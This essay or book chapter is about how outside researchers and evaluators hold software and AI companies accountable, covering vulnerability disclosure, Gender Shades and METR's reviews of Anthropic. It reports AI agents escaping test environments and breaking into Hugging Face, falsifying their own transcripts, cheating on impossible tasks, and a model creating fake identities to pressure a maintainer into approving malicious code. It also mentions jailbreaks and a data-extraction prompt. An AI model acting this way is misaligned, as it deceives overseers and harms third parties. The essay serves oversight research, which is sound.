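Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, decides for itself when to publish the flaws it finds. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors choose the timing for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team switched to a standard deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes the flaw even if there is no fix. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under this rule and had published only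 95 of them before users could get a fix.

Project Zero has much of the protection that structured opposition requires. Apple can't choose its researchers, cut their pay or edit their reports, and Google competes with Apple. The team also reports faults in Google's own products, but only as long as Google tolerates it. It seldom needs a vendor's cooperation to find a fault, because it can test software that anyone can get.

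The high rate of fixes doesn't prove that deadlines work, since vendors might have fixed most of these faults anyway. Project Zero also says that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it has no comparison group. Schoen (2022) reviewed the team's figures and warned that they can change just because researchers choose different targets. Some vendors also prioritize Project Zero's reports over reports without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

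### From lawsuits to bounties

Vendors once tried to silence such researchers. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco had the pages for a talk about a flaw in its routers torn out of a conference's printed materials, then sued Michael Lynn, the researcher who gave the talk anyway. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards.

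Other companies paid for the information. The browser maker Netscape offered rewards in 1995, Google started in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. These schemes, called bug bounties, pay outsiders who report a valid fault and follow the rules, and many include a promise not to sue. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research.

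A bounty gives researchers an income and some legal protection, but it can also bring them back under the company's control. The company decides which faults count and how much to pay for them, and it may pay only if the researcher keeps quiet. A researcher who agrees to this gives up the threat of publication that makes a disclosure deadline effective.

### Publication speeds up fixes and attacks

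*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records of vulnerabilities from the early 2000s to test whether vendors release fixes faster once a fault is public. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from about 100 days to about 40.

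A simple comparison can give the opposite answer. In the team's data for 2001 to 2003, published vulnerabilities went unfixed longer than those that only the vendor knew about. Finders probably kept the most serious vulnerabilities private, and vendors fixed those first, so a fair comparison has to account for severity.

Attackers also read public reports of vulnerabilities. Researchers who compared full with limited disclosure found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. Another team identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had lasted 312 days on average, so the lack of disclosure hadn't protected the victims. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

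Project Zero replies that a single report rarely gives an attacker a working attack. Most attacks combine several vulnerabilities, and anyone skilled enough to do the remaining work could usually find another way in. This argument is less convincing now that AI can do much of the work that used to need an expert.

AI has also changed how long a vulnerability stays secret. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of independently finding a vulnerability that someone else has already found. Over 90 days, they have about a 9% chance of finding it. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%, and a 30-day deadline would reduce that to 26%.

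Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team used to wait an extra 30 days after a fix so that users could install it, but has stopped because attackers can now work out the vulnerability from the fix almost at once. It has also ended most other exceptions. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

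Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also feared that companies would fix the faults Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The team decided to phase in the change because of these objections.

Volunteers may find it harder than Apple or Microsoft to adapt. Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes were already "bursting at the seams" in April.

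AI companies now set deadlines for other people's software too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet published some serious vulnerabilities whose 90 days had run out, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor expects the critic to enforce it. Project Zero has extended its deadlines in 10 of about 2,100 cases.

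### What a press release did for the neighbours

Publicity may also influence companies that no critic has examined. Matthew Johnson, one of the economists who studied federal workplace inspections, tested this using a rule at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Local newspapers and trade publications often ran the story.

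Johnson used the same method as the studies of close union elections, comparing what happened around firms with penalties just above and just below the cut-off. Firms just above it were far more likely to appear in the news. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so firms had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it. He looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector and area, because their managers were the most likely to have seen the story.

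*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that these other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports 73% fewer violations within about three miles. By comparison, a typical OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace. The improvement was smaller further away, but slides by Johnson (2022) show that it reached as far as 50 kilometres.

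Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A draft of the same study (Johnson 2017) put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Even if the number is 40, a press release takes very little effort for its effect, given that OSHA and its state counterparts can inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year.

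The effect appeared only in areas with strong unions, where workplaces improved whether or not they had a union themselves. Johnson thinks employers acted because workers could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If managers had just become more afraid of inspectors, we would expect some improvement in areas with weak unions too.

This may limit the effect of publicity in AI, where few employees belong to a union, although AI researchers are hard to replace and can threaten to join a rival. The press releases also came from an agency that had inspected the workplace and imposed a penalty. A researcher who publishes a fault in an AI model has no such authority, so she has to convince people with her evidence alone.

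### Naming facial-analysis companies

The best-known test of such evidence in AI concerned software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. They chose photographs of members of parliament so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. *Gender Shades* found that all three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

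The researchers borrowed the procedure of coordinated disclosure. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the share of faces that each product got wrong.

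| Company | Named in early 2018? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 35% | 4% | Under 1% |
| IBM | Yes | 35% | 17% | Under 1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 23% | 0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31% | 0% |

The named companies improved most where the first study had found the most mistakes, and Microsoft and IBM referred to that study when they released their updates. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they couldn't have trained their products on them. This is good evidence that publicity influenced at least Microsoft and IBM.

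The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Also, with only five companies, the three named ones would be the three most accurate one time in ten even if publicity had no effect.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM tried to do better, but it collected photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them. A more accurate product can still do harm if the police use it to watch protesters. In 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, but by then mass protests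 over racism and policing had added to the pressure.

### Faults that outsiders can show and companies can fix

Exposure worked in these cases partly because the evidence was hard to dispute. A vendor can run Project Zero's code and watch its software fail, and Microsoft could photograph a varied group of people and count its software's mistakes. Milgrom and Roberts' argument for opposition also depends on the critic having proof. It also helped that the companies knew how to fix the faults and that anyone could check whether they had.

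In 2023 a team of mostly Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked the request, but the team pointed out that this stopped only one way of extracting the data, which the model had still memorised.

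Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, raise the same difficulty. A company can block one prompt within hours, yet a slightly different one may work the next day. A 30-day deadline makes little sense for a fault that nobody knows how to fix, although customers still learn from publication that the fault exists.

Rare faults are hard to demonstrate. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. The company may then be unable to reproduce the fault, or may already have changed the model.

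The threat to publish is also less credible when the details are very dangerous. A responsible researcher who got a model to explain how to make a biological weapon would not post the conversation, and the company knows this. One of Project Zero's practices could help. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it has publicly announced the report, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists the running deadlines, such as those for faults it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026. A similar public list for AI would let anyone see how long a company had known about a dangerous fault without showing how to exploit it.

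### Protection for independent AI researchers

Someone who tests whether a model will help with a crime looks much like a criminal to the company, which may close her account long before she has tried 30,000 conversations. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it would produce near-copies of film stills.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting a university or other independent body approve researchers, and by giving anyone who was suspended a fair appeal. The second promise matters more for AI than for most software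 because a company can cut off a researcher's access to a chatbot that runs on its computers, whereas she can keep examining a phone she owns even if its maker objects.

If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can withdraw protection from whichever critic embarrasses it most. Having an outside body decide under agreed rules would move the arrangement closer to structured opposition, provided the company couldn't leave whenever it liked.

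American law gives outside researchers limited help. The Justice Department's 2022 policy concerns criminal charges, so a company can still sue. The policy was also written for security research, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias can't be sure that it covers her. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

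A safe harbour doesn't ensure that anyone will act on a report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security faults, and a central body that passes reports to everyone affected. The central body would be useful because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may stay exposed, along with the many businesses that build products on their models.

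AI companies have begun to pay for some of these reports. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded, has published a study of how bug bounties could apply to harms such as bias, and Twitter ran a small contest of this kind in 2021. Frontier developers have mostly offered bounties for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI promised $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past its biological safeguards on every question in a set, but it chose the participants and made them sign a confidentiality agreement. It is reasonable to keep a successful prompt secret, but harder to justify concealing that someone found one.

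Even with complete legal protection, independent researchers could test only what a company has released. The models that escaped from test environments in 2026 were research models that outsiders could not use, so legal protection would not have let critics find those faults first.

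## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies by agreement

An outsider who wants to study a model before its release usually needs the developer's permission. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic, has negotiated for such permission since 2023 and usually publishes the terms. Its reports are the best record of what outside evaluators can do under agreements with AI companies, and in them METR admits that it left some things out.

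### From early tests to a full review

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its first tests covered early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said it had worked under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation would need. It also warned people not to assume that it officially oversaw the labs or that it would speak up if it saw something alarming.

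METR saw much more material in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to review the company's case that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft critique by its stress-testing team, and its staff answered follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR replied that a model might act on bad goals without spelling them out.

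An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The count fell partly because Anthropic fixed problems in its report. METR also asked Anthropic to tell readers more about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and the final report did. This is good evidence that METR influenced the report, because METR describes both the request and the change that followed. But the changes only improved the report, and METR acknowledged that a developer who tried to game such a review could probably have succeeded.

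### Four companies and a silent exit

In early 2026 METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and supervised AI internally. METR wanted to know whether a company's AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

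METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

No company could veto the report, but each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. A company could also withdraw at any time before approving that information, and METR would not tell the public that it had withdrawn. Each company got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

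The silent exit weakens one of the main protections in the theory of disclosure. In Milgrom and Roberts' model, a sophisticated judge learns from silence because she assumes that a company with good results would show them. She can't do this if she doesn't know which companies had the chance to disclose results. Suppose one company in five has a serious problem and every such company withdraws. The published report would then list no serious problems at any participant, just as it would if the whole industry were safe.

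METR also admits that it mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR objected to fairly few redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas in nuclear power, INPO's yearly ranking is one of the things that make executives pay attention.

METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. That is a reasonable standard, and METR stands by its conclusions. But unless METR was equally strict with weak claims that flattered a company, the report makes the companies look slightly better than they are. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls.

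### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's later risk reports are a better test of influence, because METR sometimes described a problem before Anthropic had decided what to do about it. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the public version and one of a revised draft that Anthropic had sent to METR.

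It did the same for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

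METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 people had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%. The survey also included a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher level of danger in or out, and a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

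Five of the 16 people surveyed at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Checking only the worrying answers can also distort a survey without any pressure. If one person in five had misunderstood the question, Anthropic would have corrected about one mistake among the five worrying answers and left about two among the 11 reassuring ones.

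One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible sign that the model was automating research.

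METR sent Anthropic two reviews on 27 April and published them on 8 May. The first covers the report as it stood, and the second covers it as Anthropic planned to revise it. In the second, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted employee and one minor issue. Both reviews include its complaints about the survey's design and its objection that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automates all of it. Anthropic could easily correct its description of the survey, but it would have needed a new survey to strengthen the evidence.

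Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it redacted nothing, even though the review called the company's evidence inadequate. METR's agreement that the risk was low may have made this easier. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Such public notice makes a veto harder to use, whereas companies could withdraw from the four-company report silently and with almost no consequences.

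METR had also urged Anthropic to report more direct measures of how fast its research was moving. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, estimated how much AI had sped up its research. The estimate may reflect METR's advice, but Anthropic was already monitoring for such a speed-up in February, and the subject had become much more pressing since.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, which it presented as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing sensitive information. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

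By then, METR had been working inside the company for two months. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined private data on training, staffing and test scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

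METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it previously had in two. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was quite unsure.

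The estimate of the overall rate is also uncertain. METR combined many benchmarks into one score and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's judgement of "around twice" therefore rests partly on other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down.

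The table compares the terms of METR's main engagements in 2026.

| Published | What METR examined | Could a company block publication? | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, four companies | Internal models and private information | No, but each could withdraw silently | Some non-public details |
| May, Anthropic's February report | The report, extra documents and answers to questions | Yes | Nothing |
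| October, part of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Yes | Nothing |
| November, acceleration at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | No, it could only redact | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the third review used the older terms, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed a great deal when it had no veto, but nothing when it had one, probably because METR had seen more that was worth hiding when there was no veto. A count of redactions is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because a company has nothing to redact if the evaluator has seen only what it planned to publish.

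Anthropic also influenced the scope of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under structured opposition, a critic could have asked a regulator or an arbitrator to restore the check, but METR could only tell readers what had happened.

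### An early warning threshold

In its second November document, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

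A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement was literally consistent with it, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

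METR published this on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones.

The order of events doesn't prove that METR influenced Anthropic's statement, though it may have. METR's finding about the rate of progress bears directly on one of Anthropic's two stated reasons, and the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had publicly concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the private August report shows that Anthropic knew months earlier that it was close to the threshold, and Anthropic had trained newer models since. Its lawyers may also have insisted on the statement, because American law lets investors sue if a company's filing leaves out something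 important. And Anthropic didn't accept METR's point about the July models, since it said its decision was based on future models.

Drafts of the filing might settle the question by showing whether Anthropic decided before or after reading METR's findings. METR's effect on what the public knows is much clearer. Without METR, outsiders wouldn't have learned that the private and public versions of the August report differed on how close the company was.

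The case is also an unusually easy test of Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism. An outside expert's finding that the company's products are improving twice as fast as before alarmed people who worry about safety, but investors could read it as good news. A company about to sell shares may not mind that kind of publicity. The check that Anthropic dropped, on how much computing power it gave to safety, might have embarrassed it without pleasing investors.

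### Facts, analysis and published evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between an outside evaluator generating new facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing evidence the company already has. He also distinguishes between publishing evidence and publishing only the conclusions drawn from it.

METR gathered new evidence when it tested the four companies' internal models. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were almost entirely analysis, so it criticised the survey of 16 employees but didn't run a better one. The November assessment involved both. METR interviewed staff itself, but it took the benchmark scores from Anthropic and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. An analyst who relies on a company's data can catch bad reasoning, as METR did with the survey, but may miss a fault that the company never tested for.

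When an evaluator publishes only conclusions, readers also have to trust its judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team didn't fully agree about the rate of progress. Research on forensic experts found that they favoured the side that hired them mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's redactions therefore hide some of the evidence that would benefit most from a second opinion.

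In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove, and that evaluators should instead investigate open questions the way scientists do. Published evidence would let competing companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private. It would also let outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, help set standards. And it would let everyone judge the evaluators, so companies would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

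Anthropic defends its redactions on practical grounds similar to those it gave for employing evaluators. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the information had commercial value and rivals could use it to speed up their own work. The second reason is also a safety argument, because someone who wants AI development to slow down wouldn't want Anthropic's methods to spread. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what is dangerous to reveal, and METR didn't endorse its reasoning.

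A second evaluator, or a committee of scientists sworn to secrecy, could examine the unpublished evidence and say whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information, an order the company couldn't withdraw from as it could from an agreement with METR.

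### Can an invited evaluator restrain a company?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't really independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. On this view, the arrangement may do harm, because people who think METR is supervising the company will see less need for a regulator that could actually do so.

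METR does lack a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor has a legal right to see the books and can impose penalties, while METR needs the company's invitation. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In Scholz's model of regulation, cooperation lasts because the regulator can retaliate against a company that cheats. METR can retaliate only by publishing what the company allows, or by leaving.

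METR's independence is harder to judge. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses the companies' models for free. Some of its staff are also close to lab employees, and it works in a research centre that hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules accountants follow would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

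Bak-Coleman had imagined an evaluator who gets a job offer from the lab he is assessing. A similar case has since occurred at METR, where a member of the acceleration team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict checked that person's work. This was sensible, but it depended on METR's own rules and honesty.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics attack some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long warned about AI. If these critics are right, such evaluators may instead be too inclined to find danger. An evaluator can have both friends at a lab and strong fears about its products, and nobody has measured which affects METR's reports more.

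Defenders of the arrangement can answer that an adversary without access would know less, and the November assessment supports them. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe. A hostile watchdog could not have obtained those scores without a leak, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have invited one to spend eleven weeks with its researchers.

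METR can also pass what it learns to people with more power than it has. Its president testified to the US Senate in September 2026, after METR had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators can write laws or demand documents based on what an invited evaluator learns. This answers part of Gyges' objection, but only for findings the evaluator is free to share.

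So METR can inform the public and sometimes correct a company's account of itself, but there is little evidence that it can make a company do something that hurts its business. None of the changes that clearly followed from its reviews of Anthropic's reports delayed a model or lost the company a sale. METR might still make such delays or losses unnecessary if staff work more carefully because they know it will read their work. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate after someone rechecked their readings, but they didn't choose who checked them.

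### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much trust an audit deserves. Their paper on frontier AI auditing, from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels:

1. An outside team examines a particular system for a limited time with limited access. This is roughly the best current practice.
2. Auditors see much more private information and look at the company as well as its models, so they rely less on what the company tells them.
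3. The audit is strong enough to detect serious deception by the company.
4. Auditors check the company continuously and could catch even a determined attempt to deceive them. Governments could rely on such an audit to enforce a treaty.

They want every frontier developer to start at the first level and the most advanced ones to reach the second soon. The third and fourth levels require methods that don't exist yet. During its months at Anthropic, METR had second-level access to some kinds of information. But METR was investigating an open question rather than checking claims against a standard, as an auditor does, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. An evaluator can't rule out deception if the company may withhold information without giving a reason.

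The proposal also includes rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, work under standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between an audit team and a developer. METR already discloses conflicts of interest and refuses companies' money. A cooling-off period would go further by stopping a company from hiring the people who were assessing it.

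The assurance scale measures how hard it would be to fool the auditor. It doesn't measure how opposed the auditor is to the company, and it doesn't cover what happens after a bad finding. An auditor at the fourth level could be completely neutral, and a hostile watchdog without access would never reach even the first level.

### Government evaluators

A government can hire evaluators who don't need donations or contracts from AI companies. Britain set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, within a government department in November 2023. It can draw on government experts in weapons and hacking, some of whose knowledge is secret. METR has less of this expertise, so when it reviewed the February risk report, it didn't look deeply into whether automated AI research would come before automated weapons research.

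The institute also tests models itself. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. In Shlegeris's terms, this test generated a new fact, which did not depend on what Anthropic chose to include in the data it supplied.

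But the institute gets its access by agreement too. The government gave it no power to demand a model, block a release or fine a developer, and the institute does not certify models as safe. In April 2024, months after leading companies had promised to cooperate with government testing, Politico reported that most had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Access has improved a lot since then. America's equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began by testing models under voluntary agreements.

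Public funding doesn't guarantee that an evaluator's interests are opposed to a company's, either. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country and help modernise its services. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how public services could use Claude. The institute's staff don't answer to Anthropic, but the ministers above them have reasons to stay on good terms with it. The institute also helps fund METR, so a regulator who consulted both would not get two fully independent opinions.

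Unlike both, the European Commission has the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model, require the company to give it access, and appoint independent experts to do the work. METR already has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator appointed by the Commission would not have to worry that a harsh report would end its access, and a company that refused access could face a fine.

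## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR has also investigated harm that had already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of that month, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine how the agents had behaved. The inquiry shows how much outsiders can examine with a company's consent after an accident.

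### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them as a contractor. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI fixed the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

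1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a fair question because perhaps 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer also moves some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

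The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The team could not use the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using this model. The investigators had the right to outline the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

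### What cooperation gained

The investigators' main evidence was transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. In its first draft, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete this evidence was.

OpenAI invited the team back, and on the second visit they tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the senders, but found only three. Their draft of 7 August described this as a limitation. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and offered the team a much fuller set.

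By the third visit the team had about 1,300 transcripts. They could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a particular agent.

A few days before the 7 August draft, the team had offered to finish with the incomplete data as long as the report admitted the gaps, and OpenAI had accepted. OpenAI may have changed its mind because the gaps turned out to be so large, or because it didn't want to publish beside a report that called its evidence incomplete. The extra access mattered because the investigators didn't discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total.

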